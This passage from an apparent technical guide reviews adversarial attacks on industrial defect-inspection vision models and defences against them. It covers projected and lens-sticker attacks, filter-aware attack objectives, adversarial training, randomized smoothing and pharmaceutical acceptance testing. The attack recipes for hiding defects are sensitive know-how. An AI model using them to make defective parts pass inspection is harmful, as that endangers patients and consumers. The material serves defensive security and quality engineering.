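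An attacker could similarly hide a pattern in the barcode or type label on a part. But the attacker would need the model to label a defective part "good", while at the checkout any wrong product counts as a success. A small label beside a scratch also leaves the scratch visible, so the pattern has to affect the model's output more than the scratch does.

### What a factory changes

All of these experiments used cars, cards, groceries or household objects. An inspection station differs from those settings in ways that both help and hinder an attacker.

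Fixtures and constant lighting help the attacker because they remove much of the variation that the pattern would otherwise have to tolerate. If every part sits in exactly the same place under the same lamp, pattern A from the earlier example would be good enough. The strips around the car may also have failed for a reason that wouldn't apply in a factory, where a pattern on the fixture beside the part would appear in the same place in every image. The attacker wouldn't have to touch the part either.

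It is less clear that preparing a pattern for fewer conditions makes it stronger. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow weakened their patterns, and the roof pattern did reduce confidence by only 54% with simulated weather, compared with 73% without it. But the detector's mAP was slightly lower with the weather-trained pattern, 4.1 instead of 6.0, which suggests that this pattern was stronger.

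Tight framing makes the attack harder. If the software crops the image to the part, as on the vial line, the model never receives a pattern placed on the fixture. A pattern on the part has to fit within the crop and takes up a large share of the part's surface. A pattern 56 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel image, would be hard to overlook on a bare metal part.

Greyscale cameras remove colour contrast, so red and green areas of equal brightness look the same. This protects against a pattern made for a colour camera, but an attacker who knows the station uses greyscale can compute the pattern in grey. Schack and colleagues also found that reducing the number of colours in the image barely weakened their digital pattern.

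Several viewing angles are a greater obstacle to an attacker, because the pattern looks different in each view, and on a rotating part it may be out of sight while the defect is still visible.

An added pattern is probably least likely to work when the model compares parts with a known good appearance. The detectors in the experiments above search for particular objects and ignore everything else, so a strange pattern doesn't count against the attacker. An anomaly detector, however, can flag a bright sticker as an anomaly. With PatchCore, every region of the sticker and its edges would have to score below the threshold, along with any defect that remains visible, so the pattern's features would have to resemble those of a normal surface. Paint or filler in the colour of the part might achieve this more easily, with no knowledge of the model.

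### Patterns made of light

Attackers can also project a pattern instead of printing it. PAPLA, a method by Biton and colleagues, does this and replaces the simulated photographs with real ones. It projects a pattern onto the object, photographs the result, adjusts the pattern with an existing attack such as DPatch, and projects it again. The adjustments therefore account for the effects of the real lamp, surface and camera.

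The table shows the confidence of a YOLOv3 detector after attacks with DPatch. The last column shows the higher of the scores from two lenses of a stereo camera.

| Object | Printed pattern | Projected, one lens | Projected, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Projected patterns were far more effective than printed ones when the detector used a single lens. At a confidence threshold of 0.50, the detector would have missed all four objects. Adding a second lens, only slightly to the side of the first, would have let it detect three of them. A station that photographs a part from many directions should be harder still to fool with one projected pattern.

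The attack's effect also depended on the set-up. Biton and colleagues ran it 81 times on the model car with different projectors, distances, angles and levels of room light. The median fall in confidence was 45% with the camera straight in front of the car, but 6% to 11% when the angle changed by 20 degrees. The strongest projector gave a median fall of 30%, compared with 7% for the weakest. Varying the room light between 100 and 400 lux made no significant difference.

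Distance had the largest effect, with a median fall of under 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector couldn't find the car even without a pattern, so the attack worked best near the limit of the detector's range. If the same is true of defects, faint ones would be the easiest to hide.

Projection removed all of the detector's confidence on white, light grey and yellow cups, but less than half on blue and orange cups. A projector can only add light, so dark parts would probably be difficult targets. Polished metal might reflect the beam away from the camera or into it as glare.

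PAPLA requires a stationary object and a clear path from the projector to its surface. A part in a fixture is stationary, but perhaps only for a fraction of a second. An attacker might compute a pattern on one part while the production line is stopped and then project it onto later parts, if it also works when the defect is somewhere else. They would also have to install the projector inside or near the station, where someone might notice its light.

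### Stickers on the lens and changes to the lamp

A sticker on the lens affects every image, so nobody has to touch the parts being inspected. In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023) used a single translucent strip of coloured film to disrupt a YOLOv5 detector that recognises Chinese traffic signs. The equipment cost less than $7.

The attack varies only the strip's position, width, colour and opacity, so it has far fewer values to choose than a printed pattern with thousands of pixels. It searches for these values with particle swarm optimisation instead of gradients. The search tests a group of candidate strips, then moves each one towards the best settings that it and the whole group have found so far. This is a black-box attack because the search needs only the detector's labels and confidences.

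In digital tests, a strip one tenth as wide as the image succeeded 40% of the time at an opacity of 0.1 and 94% of the time at 0.3. Real strips succeeded in 78% and 96% of video frames in two indoor tests and in 88% outdoors. In the indoor test with the lower rate, success varied with distance, from 45% at 7 metres to 93% at 5.8 metres.

Any frame in which the detector missed the sign or mislabeled it counted as a success, but in inspection only a missed detection would let a defective part pass. The strip appears in the same place in images of good and defective parts. If it raised the scores of good parts, false rejects would increase and somebody would probably inspect the camera. An attacker who wants defective parts to pass therefore needs a strip that lowers their scores without disturbing those of good parts, which is a stricter requirement than confusing a traffic-sign detector.

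Other attacks alter only the light. Tiliwalidi and colleagues describe earlier attacks that used laser beams, projectors or a shadow cast by a piece of cardboard. They note that sunlight interferes with laser points and that one projector attack works only at night. An enclosed inspection station keeps out daylight, which would remove these two obstacles for an attacker who could get a light source inside.

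In a factory, the simplest thing to change is the station's own lamp. Moving it could make a shallow scratch disappear from the image, and turning it up until the metal appears pure white would do the same. Neither change requires knowledge of the network, and both could hide the defect from a person looking at the image. They would also alter the images of good parts, which gives staff a chance to notice.

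## Defences, and their conflict with detecting faint defects

Most defences are designed to keep a model's output the same when an image changes slightly. This suits a model that distinguishes cats from trucks, but an inspection model has to detect faint scratches, which also change the image of a good part only slightly. A defence that works well on everyday photographs can therefore make an inspection model miss more defects.

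### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is learning. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT*, write its goal as

min over *θ* of E[max *J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*)], with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

Here *θ* stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training images. The maximum is the attacker's task, which is to find the change *δ* within the budget that raises the loss most. The minimum is ordinary training, except that it now lowers the loss on attacked images. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack such as FGSM or PGD approximates it. The FGSM version in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) runs as follows:

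1. Take a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Use FGSM to make an altered copy of every image.
3. Give each copy the label of its original, so that an altered picture of a scratched part still counts as "defective".
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on originals and copies together, then go on to the next batch.

Making the copies with PGD takes longer, but a network trained only against FGSM may still fail against PGD.

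RobustBench, a public ranking, gives an idea of how well adversarial training works on a standard problem. It tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and covers 98 models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 grey levels (*VanillaBench*, 2026). *Auto-ART* (2026) lists several of these models as they stood in March 2026. One classified 88.74% of unaltered images correctly and 66.10% under attack, while another reached 93.69% and 63.89%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a deeper network of the same family in first place. The attack still removed about a quarter of the correct answers from the model that scored 88.74%, even though CIFAR-10's ten categories look much more different from each other than good and defective parts do.

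In *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, García, García and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 detector on 5,000 images of defective laser welds on common rails, which distribute fuel in engines. For further training, they used an attack that alters each image until the detector reports no defect, which is the dangerous case in inspection. They then added random noise to the altered images and retrained the detector on these and the originals.

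On unaltered images, this raised mAP@50 from 0.84 with ordinary augmentation (such as flipped and rotated copies) to 0.86. Training on attacked images without the noise gave 0.82. On images with simulated corruptions, the full method gained 0.02 to 0.04 over ordinary augmentation, and the version without noise gained at most 0.01. García and colleagues didn't train a version with noise alone, so the noise may account for most of the benefit. They also never attacked the finished detector, so its resistance to attack is unknown.

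Ghosh and colleagues trained their circuit-board classifier on ordinary images and then on FGSM images in every round. Before the final test, they used a filter to remove attacked images from the test set. The accuracy they call high was therefore measured mostly on images that the filter had classified as clean, and it can't show how well the classifier handles attacked images that the filter misses. Of the inspection models, PatchGuard and COBRA, the detector by Mirzaei and colleagues, still have the clearest results under attack, but making them resistant lowered their accuracy on unaltered images.

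### Filters that flag attacked images

A filter is meant to detect attacked images before they reach the inspection model, which stays unchanged. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) built one for the decorative shaver part from the Philips attack tests, using 1,194 images, some unaltered and some altered with PGD.

Their best version describes each image with a single number, its structural similarity to a blank white picture. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups images with similar numbers, without needing labels. DBSCAN made at most one mistake in separating attacked from unattacked images, and k-means, a simpler algorithm, made none.

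The task was easy, however, because a person could see the difference too. Two models trained with labels did hardly better than guessing on the same features, and since labels normally help, there may be an error in the evaluation. Rožanec and colleagues tried only one kind of attack and left testing changes that people can't see for later work. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker would have a great deal of freedom, because they could choose tens of thousands of pixel values while keeping only one number within its normal range.

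The screw-thread system in *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* has a filter against the transparency trick. The filter makes two greyscale versions of each file. One uses the colours alone, as most models read them, and the other is blended with a white background, as a person would see it. It raises an alarm if the brightness histograms of the two versions overlap by less than 0.05 or if their mean squared difference exceeds 0.01. The check takes under 20 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so it would fit into most production cycles.

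Without the filter, the transparency attack cut the detector's recall from 0.794 to 0.128, although another part of the paper gives the recall before the attack as 0.958. The two versions of an image that the filter compares are identical if the file has no transparency, even if an attacker has changed the colours. The filter therefore can't detect FGSM, PGD or the colour shift that reduced recall to 0.373 in the same tests. An attacker who does use transparency could make the two versions differ by 25 grey levels at every pixel and still stay just under the filter's limit of 0.01, provided that their histograms overlapped a little.

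The system also monitors the detector's output for sudden changes in the number of boxes, which might reveal an attack that adds false ones. But an attack that hides a defect leaves an image with no boxes, as most good parts do. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* acknowledges that attacks designed around its defence remain underexplored, so neither filter has been tested against one.

### Attackers who know about the filter

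An attacker who knows the filter can include it in the calculation. If the filter gives an image a suspicion score *d*(*x*) and raises an alarm above *t*, the attacker looks for an altered image *x′* that minimises

max(0, *s*(*x′*) − *τ*) + *λ* · max(0, *d*(*x′*) − *t*),

where *s* is the inspection score, *τ* the reject threshold and *λ* a weight. Suppose *τ* is 0.40 and *t* is 0.50. An ordinary attack might lower a scratched part's score from 0.63 to 0.10 but raise the suspicion score to 0.90, which triggers the alarm. An attack that includes the filter might stop at 0.38 and 0.45. The part passes both checks, because the attacker never needed a score as low as 0.10.

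Two studies of person detectors show how much this knowledge can help an attacker. Both used a published method, AdvPatch, to make patches that hide people from a Faster R-CNN detector. The attacker ignored the filters in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, but took them into account in Li and colleagues' tests. LGS smooths areas where brightness changes sharply, SAC cuts out suspected patches, and Jedi looks for unusually disordered areas and repaints them. The table gives average precision out of 100.

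| Filter | Attacker ignores the filter | Attacker allows for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 37.3 |
| LGS | 60.9 | 24.1 |
| SAC | 84.2 | 57.1 |
| Jedi | 73.8 | 64.4 |

The detectors and test images may differ, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results without a filter are close, while those for LGS and SAC differ by at least 27 points. With LGS, the detector did worse than with no filter. In Li and colleagues' comparison, none of the ten defences without adversarial training kept the average precision above 6 against patterns that cover all of a person's clothing.

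*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single mechanism stops every attack. Defensive distillation, one of the defences it describes, reduced an attack's success on one network from 95% to under 0.5%, partly by shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. This stops an attacker who needs those gradients, but a surrogate model without the defence would give the attacker usable ones.

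### Training against patches

PBCAT, the method of Li and colleagues, extends adversarial training to patches. For each object in a training image, the software has a 50% chance of adding a patch at a random place inside the object's box. It divides the patch into 64 small squares, measures how strongly the loss responds to each, and keeps only the half that affect it most. It also adds a faint attack of up to 4 grey levels to the whole image. The software uses one gradient calculation for both the attack and the weight update, so training takes about as much computation as usual.

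The defence raised the detector's average precision under AdvPatch from 37.3 to 77.6, and lowered it on unaltered photographs only from 96.2 to 95.4. Against the two patterns for whole garments, precision rose from 0.2 to 60.2 and from 0.3 to 56.4. The faint noise contributed a great deal, since with patches alone the result under AdvPatch was only 35.4. Li and colleagues attacked image files in these tests. They also ran the detector on videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing and report that it detected the people in most frames.

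Li and colleagues did not train a defect detector, and their method, PBCAT, might need changes to work on defects. PBCAT sets the patch's width from the diagonal of the object's box. For a person in a square box, the patch covers 16% of the box before the software discards half of the patch. For a scratch 30 pixels long and 3 wide, the patch would be about 8.5 pixels square, nearly three times as wide as the scratch. In Li and colleagues' tests, doubling the patch size lowered precision under AdvPatch from 78.3 to 63.4, probably because large patches destroy too much of the object. The normal patch size could cause the same problem for small defects.

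### Painting over patches, and over defects

Wang and colleagues take a different approach in their system, APEX, which needs no retraining. It works in three stages:

1. Run the detector with a very low confidence limit of 0.1, and crop the image to the boxes it finds. Most patches lower an object's confidence enough to hide it at the normal limit, but not this far.
2. Search each crop for areas whose texture doesn't match their surroundings and for abrupt edges, then outline the suspicious areas.
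3. Fill these areas with a texture that continues the surroundings, and run the detector again.

APEX cut the success rate of a printed patch attack against a YOLOv3 detector from 23.4% to 1.9% with the patch three metres from the camera. Wang and colleagues also attacked their own system with patches designed to disturb its first two stages. They report that precision fell only slightly, but they call this partial robustness, and the test included only their own attacks.

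APEX takes 7 to 9 seconds per image on one graphics processor and 1.2 seconds on eight, while the vial line allows half a second per strip. A more basic problem is that its third stage could erase real defects. Like a patch, a scratch on smooth metal has abrupt edges and doesn't match its surroundings, so the software could replace it with smooth metal and make the part look good to the model. A station could avoid this by rejecting every part with a suspicious area instead of repairing the image. However, this would cause false rejects, since APEX wrongly marked clean areas in 6% to 19% of cases, depending on the type of patch.

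*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a test of DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean attacked images, on pictures of leather. DiffPure removed the attack but also erased the colour defects, so the anomaly detector missed them. The paper proposes a detector, AdvRAD, in which one generator both cleans the image and scores the anomaly, so that the defect doesn't disappear before scoring.

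### Randomized smoothing

The defences above rest on test results, and a stronger attack may still defeat them. Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The software classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority verdict:

1. Train a classifier on noisy images so that it can cope with noise.
2. Make many copies of the new image, and add a random number to every pixel of every copy. The numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.
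3. Classify all the copies and count the verdicts.
4. Use the count to calculate a lower limit *p* for the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority verdict.
5. If *p* is above one half, issue the verdict with a certified radius of

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With *σ* = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. No change shorter than this can alter the majority verdict, however clever the attack. The length of a change is

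‖*δ*‖ = √(*δ₁*² + *δ₂*² + …), summed over all pixels.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A change of length ‖*δ*‖ can lower Φ⁻¹(*p*) by at most ‖*δ*‖/*σ*, and the majority can flip only once Φ⁻¹(*p*) reaches zero, where *p* is one half.

A radius of 0.58 offers little protection against the attacks described so far. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale picture by one grey level moves the picture a distance of 224/255 = 0.88, which is outside the radius. An attack allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels can move it 7.0. Certifying a radius of 7.0 at *p* = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3, three times the whole brightness range.

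The guarantee is also slow to compute. Showing with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99 requires classifying 688 copies, even if all get the same verdict. The 60 pictures of one vial strip would therefore need more than 41,000 classifications in half a second. Li and colleagues likewise describe certified methods for object detectors as slow and limited to very small changes.

### A certificate that covers a scratch

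The radius is too small for many attacks but large enough to cover a real defect. Take a good part and an identical part with a scratch that covers 30 pixels, each darker than the surface by 0.1, or about 26 grey levels. As a change to the image of the good part, the scratch has a length of

0.1 × √30 = 0.55.

This is less than 0.58, so a model that certifies the good part at that radius must also pass the scratched one. The escape follows from the guarantee itself, without any attacker. The model labels 99% of the noisy copies of the good image "good", and the formula implies that it labels at least 55% of the copies of the scratched image "good" too.

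The table shows the largest defect that a certificate around a good part forces the model to pass, in pixels, at *p* = 0.99.

| Contrast of the defect | *σ* = 0.25, radius 0.58 | *σ* = 0.10, radius 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (13 grey levels) | 135 pixels | 21 pixels |
| 0.10 (26 grey levels) | 33 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 0.20 (51 grey levels) | 8 pixels | 1 pixel |

Less noise lets the model catch smaller defects but reduces protection proportionally. Doubling the camera's resolution would also help the model detect faint defects at a fixed radius, since the same scratch would cover 120 pixels and have a length of 1.10. But the attacker would have four times as many pixels to alter, so an attack with the same per-pixel limit would also double in length.

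Certifying only defective parts, the ones that cause escapes, would not remove the conflict. Every good part has a possible scratched twin at a distance of 0.55, so a model that certified all these twins as defective with a radius of 0.58 would have to reject every good part. The certified radii of a good part and its twin can't add up to more than 0.55. If they are equal, each is at most 0.27, and *p* can be no higher than about 0.86 for either part.

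Adversarial training with a pixel budget has a similar limit. Suppose a stain makes part of a surface 14 grey levels darker. An image with a 7-level stain is within 8 grey levels of both the clean and the stained image, so training with a budget of 8 would require the model to label it both clean and defective. This conflict affects every defect with a contrast of up to twice the budget, however large its area. A budget of 8 therefore doesn't create the conflict for the 26-level scratch. A factory that uses adversarial training should keep the budget below half the contrast of the faintest defect it has to catch.

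Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, established the general form of this conflict. They studied small changes that alter an image's true class but not the model's answer, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. Human labellers judged that some of these changes had altered the class, even though the changes were small enough that the model was certified to keep its answer. The researchers also found that defences against the usual attacks made models worse at handling changes of this kind.

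Tramèr and colleagues had to design the changes in their experiments, but worn tools and careless handling produce them every day in a factory. They trace the problem to datasets in which very robust features are enough to predict the class. An inspection dataset with mostly deep, obvious scratches would be an example, because a model could do well on it while ignoring faint ones. The conflict may also have contributed to PatchGuard's poor result on screws, though the size of its artificial defects is another possible cause.

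A model can resist small changes to an image and still detect a missing clip or a double-printed logo, because these defects change the image by far more than the radii and budgets above. The conflict between defence and detection is serious for hairline cracks, shallow scratches and slight stains.

### Lighting, second checks and signed images

Better lighting eases the conflict. If a lamp at a low angle raises the contrast of the 30-pixel scratch from 0.1 to 0.3, the scratch's L2 norm grows from 0.55 to 1.64, well outside the certified radius of 0.58.

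Photographing a part under lamps at different angles can also help distinguish a printed pattern from a scratch. On a matte surface, a pixel's brightness is roughly the surface's reflectance multiplied by a factor for how directly the lamp strikes it. Suppose this factor is 0.8 for flat areas under one lamp and 0.6 under another. Bare metal with a reflectance of 0.5 appears as 0.40 and 0.30, and a dark printed spot with a reflectance of 0.2 appears as 0.16 and 0.12. Dividing the first picture by the second gives 1.33 for both the metal and the spot, so the print vanishes. The side of a scratch is tilted, so its factors might be 0.9 and 0.3, which give a ratio of 3. A model that inspects the divided picture would therefore detect the scratch and be little affected by the pattern. This doesn't help if a sticker covers the scratch, and it works less well on polished metal, which reflects light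 like a mirror.

A second sensor limits the damage when an attack on the camera succeeds. Ghosh and colleagues describe X-ray inspection of circuit boards, which finds hollows and cracks inside solder joints that a camera can't photograph. If a camera normally misses 2% of defective parts, an X-ray check misses 10%, and their misses are independent, then requiring both to accept a part lets 0.2% of defective parts escape. If an attack makes the camera model miss every defect, 10% escape, compared with 100% if the camera were the only check. However, a second check also increases false rejects. If each check wrongly rejects 3% of good parts, the two together reject almost 6%. The second sensor must also be able to detect the same defects as the camera, which X-ray can't do for stains.

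A rule-based check on the same image costs less, and an engineer can calculate its worst case. For example, a rule might reject a part if 30 connected pixels are at least 20 grey levels darker than their surroundings. If a scratch is 26 levels darker than the surface, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 2 levels can lighten the scratch and darken the surface, which lowers the contrast to 22, and the rule still rejects the part. If the attacker can change each pixel by 8 levels, the contrast could fall to 10, and the scratch would pass. A second rule that limits average brightness would catch somebody who turns up the lamp until the metal appears white.

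Authenticated image transfer stops attackers from altering or replacing images between the camera and the model. The camera, or a small computer attached to it, shares a secret key with the inspection server. For each picture, the sender uses the key to calculate a short code from all the pixel values and a number that increases with every picture, then sends the code with the picture. The server repeats the calculation and rejects the picture if the codes differ. Changing a single pixel by one grey level changes the code, and an attacker without the key can't produce a valid one. The increasing number prevents the attacker from resending an old picture of a good part.

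Authenticating each image with a code calculated in the camera blocks FGSM, PGD, universal perturbations and the transparency trick when they are applied to images on their way to the server. This works regardless of how well the model resists those attacks, and it doesn't affect the model's ability to detect faint defects. But the server has to check the code immediately before it processes the image, because a check on arrival would come too early to stop the attacker Anastasiou and colleagues assumed, who alters images on the server after preprocessing. Authentication also can't stop printed patterns, projected light or stickers on the lens, because these affect the image before the camera calculates the code.

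## How inspection models are tested

A factory usually accepts an inspection station after running parts of known condition through it and checking its results against those conditions. This test shows how the station performs while its lamp, fixture and camera are in good order. The factory needs further tests to learn how the station performs under a dimmer lamp or with an altered image file.

### Test parts and human inspectors

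A test set contains good parts, parts with obvious defects, and borderline parts that trained inspectors may judge differently from one day to the next. Part 3 of VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632, a German series of guidelines on machine vision, covers acceptance tests for systems that sort parts into classes. Guidance is especially detailed for injectable medicines, because a glass particle in a vial can harm a patient.

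A normal production batch can't replace a test set, because nobody knows which parts are defective and so nobody can count the defects the model misses. According to ECA Academy's *Number of samples in PQ/validation of a fully automated 100% visual inspection*, medicine makers instead pass a product-specific set through the machine repeatedly, with defects in about 20% of the containers. The defects may be real or artificial. According to ECA Academy's *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, the samples need to behave like the real product under the chosen inspection method. A scratch engraved with a laser, for example, might catch the light differently from one left by a worn gripper.

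Somebody also has to establish which test parts are defective, and people disagree. Attribute agreement analysis measures how much. Several inspectors judge every part several times, in random order and without knowing their earlier verdicts. The analyst compares each inspector's verdicts with one another, with those of colleagues, and with a reference such as a microscope examination. The station can take part as one more inspector. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

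κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the share of verdicts that match and *pₑ* the share that would match by chance. Suppose a station rejects 27 of 30 defective parts and 2 of 30 good ones. It agrees with the reference on 55 of 60 parts, or 92%, chance alone would give 50%, and kappa is 0.83. The correction matters most when defects are rare, because a station that passed every part would then agree with the reference almost every time but have a kappa of zero. Kappa counts a miss and a false reject as equally bad, so a factory still needs the miss rate.

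The Knapp test deals with borderline parts. The United States Pharmacopeia chapter *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections* describes visual inspection as "a probabilistic process", since the same inspector may reject a vial on one pass and accept it on the next. In the Knapp test, inspectors examine every vial many times, and the share of rejections is that vial's detection rate. According to A3P (2023), a pharmaceutical industry association, vials that inspectors reject at least 70% of the time form the reject zone, and the machine must at least match the inspectors' average detection rate on those vials.

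The detection rates in this table are invented.

| Vial | Inspectors | Machine | In the reject zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | yes |
| B | 96% | 100% | yes |
| C | 84% | 100% | yes |
| D | 72% | 56% | yes |
| E | 50% | 10% | no |
| Average of A to D | 88% | 89% | |

The machine passes the Knapp test, with an average detection rate of 89% against the inspectors' 88%. But it misses vial D 44% of the time, compared with 28% for the inspectors, and it nearly always misses vial E, which the test doesn't count. Vials like D and E probably also score closest to the reject threshold, so a slightly dimmer lamp or a weak attack would hide them first. A factory that uses the test should look at the detection rate for each vial as well as the average.

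### Rules for medicines and checks during production

USP's chapter 〈1790〉 is guidance. According to ECA Academy's *USP monograph <1790> "Visual Inspection of Injections" comes into force*, it explains chapter 〈790〉, which is mandatory in the United States. In the process Shabushnig (2022) outlines, staff recheck a sample of the accepted containers after the full inspection.

The European rules are stricter about automated inspection. Annex 1 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines covers sterile medicines. As PDA Letter quotes it, automated inspection must perform at least as well as manual inspection on known defects, and staff must test the equipment with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals throughout the batch.

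ECA Academy's *Which Test Sets are used in the 100% Visual Inspection?* describes a functional set that operators run before and after each batch. It may contain only obvious defects, such as large particles and empty or cracked containers. The set confirms that the cameras and the reject gate work, but an image that is 10% too dark may still show an empty vial and hide a hairline crack. Borderline reference parts are more sensitive to such changes, especially if operators record the scores as well as the verdicts. If a reference part normally scores 0.52 against a threshold of 0.40, a drop to 0.45 over two weeks reveals the problem before the first miss.

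Reference parts offer less protection against someone who alters images on purpose. If the parts always run at the start of a shift, the attacker can wait until they have passed before altering any images. Operators can make this harder by running reference parts among ordinary ones at random times.

A test should also cover what people do with rejected parts. ECA Academy's *Automated Visual Inspection* reports that some companies reinspect rejected containers by hand to recover the good ones, and warns that people may then accept defective ones. If a station misses 1% of defective parts and the second inspection accepts 10% of those the station caught, the whole process misses 10.9%.

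The EU is also preparing rules for AI in medicine manufacturing. The European Commission and PIC/S, a co-operation scheme for medicines inspectors, jointly consulted on the draft, called *Annex 22*. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that it drew about 1,300 comments and is still a draft, although the European Medicines Agency expected a final text by the end of 2026.

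The draft would require a manufacturer to:

- divide the expected inputs into subgroups, for example by type and severity of defect, and set acceptance criteria before the test
- set those criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so somebody has to measure the human inspectors first
- make the test set and each subgroup large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", for which the draft gives no number
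- assess the need for a new test after any change to the model, the system, the process or the physical objects that the model inspects
- monitor the model's performance and its input images in use, for instance to notice a change in lighting.

Monitoring by subgroup can reveal errors that people miss when they check results one at a time. Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that graded incident reports at a medicine maker. Every grade looked plausible to the person who approved it. Only a comparison over several months showed that one site's incidents never received a high grade, because the model's training data came from a different kind of site.

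The draft covers only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input, and it would keep large language models out of critical decisions. Vision-language inspection models are harder to test because their output is also supposed to depend on a written instruction. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (Samele, Lomurno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. When the instruction was to inspect one component, and images with defects elsewhere counted as normal, one model's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.663. On a new set of electrical panels, three models reached AUROCs of 0.712, 0.505 and 0.315, although such models score well on MVTec AD. Before using such a model, a factory should therefore test it on its own product with the exact wording it will use.

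The draft of Annex 22 does not require testing a model against deliberate attacks, but it does require measures to detect unauthorised changes to the model. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme of a summer 2026 workshop, includes a question for experts on whether the annex needs its own wording on tampering or the existing rules for computer systems are enough.

### How many defective parts a test needs

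If a station misses a share *m* of defective parts, the chance that it catches *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A test in which it catches all *n* supports a miss rate of at most *m*, with 95% confidence, if

(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For a miss rate of 10%, 29 parts are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. For 1%, the test needs 299. The limit is approximately 3/*n*. The last column of the table shows how many parts the test needs if the factory allows one miss.

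| Miss rate to rule out | Parts, no miss allowed | Parts, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| more than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| more than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| more than 2% | 149 | 236 |
| more than 1% | 299 | 473 |

A station's true miss rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A station that misses 0.5% of defective parts, half the permitted 1%, would catch all 299 parts only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a station would have to miss no more than about one defective part in 2,800. The station with the 0.5% miss rate would pass the 473-part test 32% of the time.

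The factory has to choose the number of parts and the number of permitted misses before testing. If it starts with 299 parts and, whenever it finds one miss, adds another 174 to switch to the test that allows one, a station with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Running 30 parts through the station ten times is not equivalent to testing 300 different parts, because a model that misses a particular hairline crack will probably miss it on most of the ten runs. Repeated runs show how much the verdict varies with the part's position and camera noise, while different parts show how well the model detects different defects. One cautious way to use both is to count a defective part as missed if the station accepts it even once.

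A perfect test result is weaker evidence when the sample is small. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that identifies six kinds of steel defect and sends uncertain cases to a person. The system decided only 33 of 270 test images automatically and identified the defect correctly in all 33. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 89.43% to 100% for this accuracy, so about one automatic decision in ten could be wrong. The formula above gives a slightly higher lower limit, 91.3%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

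### Keeping test parts out of training

These calculations assume that the test parts are a fair sample of future defects and were not used to build the model. If they were used, the model may do well because it has memorised them.

The most common mistake is to split images at random between the training and test sets instead of splitting them by part. Bosch's needle station takes 36 pictures of every needle. If 30 of them go into the training set and six into the test set, the model may recognise a scratch it trained on, so the test is a poor measure of how well it detects new scratches. All pictures of one part therefore belong in the same set. If a worn tool has left the same mark on 40 parts in a row, keeping the whole series in one set is safer.

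Cho, Hong and Park (2026), in *Training-Label Efficiency in Vision-Based Inspection of LNG Tank Cables*, show how to find related images when nobody recorded which ones belong together. They compared 7,852 pictures of cables for liquefied natural gas tanks using file hashes, which match only for identical files, and perceptual hashes, short codes that also match for images that look nearly alike. They found 276 exact duplicates and 340 near-duplicates. They put each group of matching images entirely into the training set, the set for choosing the threshold, or the final test set.

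Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya couldn't determine which of their steel images came from the same production run. They acknowledge that their model's 99.26% accuracy is therefore good evidence only of how it performs on images much like those it trained on.

Under the draft Annex 22, the final test should not use parts that developers used earlier, unless the relevant features are independent, and people who develop the model should have no access to test data taken from a common pool. The manufacturer also has to record how often it has used each test set. If engineers adjust a model after every failed test and retest it on the same parts, they gradually fit it to those parts.

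### The miss rate at the production threshold

A factory tests the threshold along with the model. Cho and colleagues chose each threshold on one set of images and fixed it before running the final test. The table gives their averages over three random divisions of the images and, for the two classifiers with few labelled defects, also over five random choices of those defects.

| Model | Threshold set on | AUROC | Miss rate | False reject rate |
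|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | good and defective cables | 0.891 | 15.2% | 23.4% |
| PatchCore | good cables, 5% above it | 0.891 | about 58% | about 4% |
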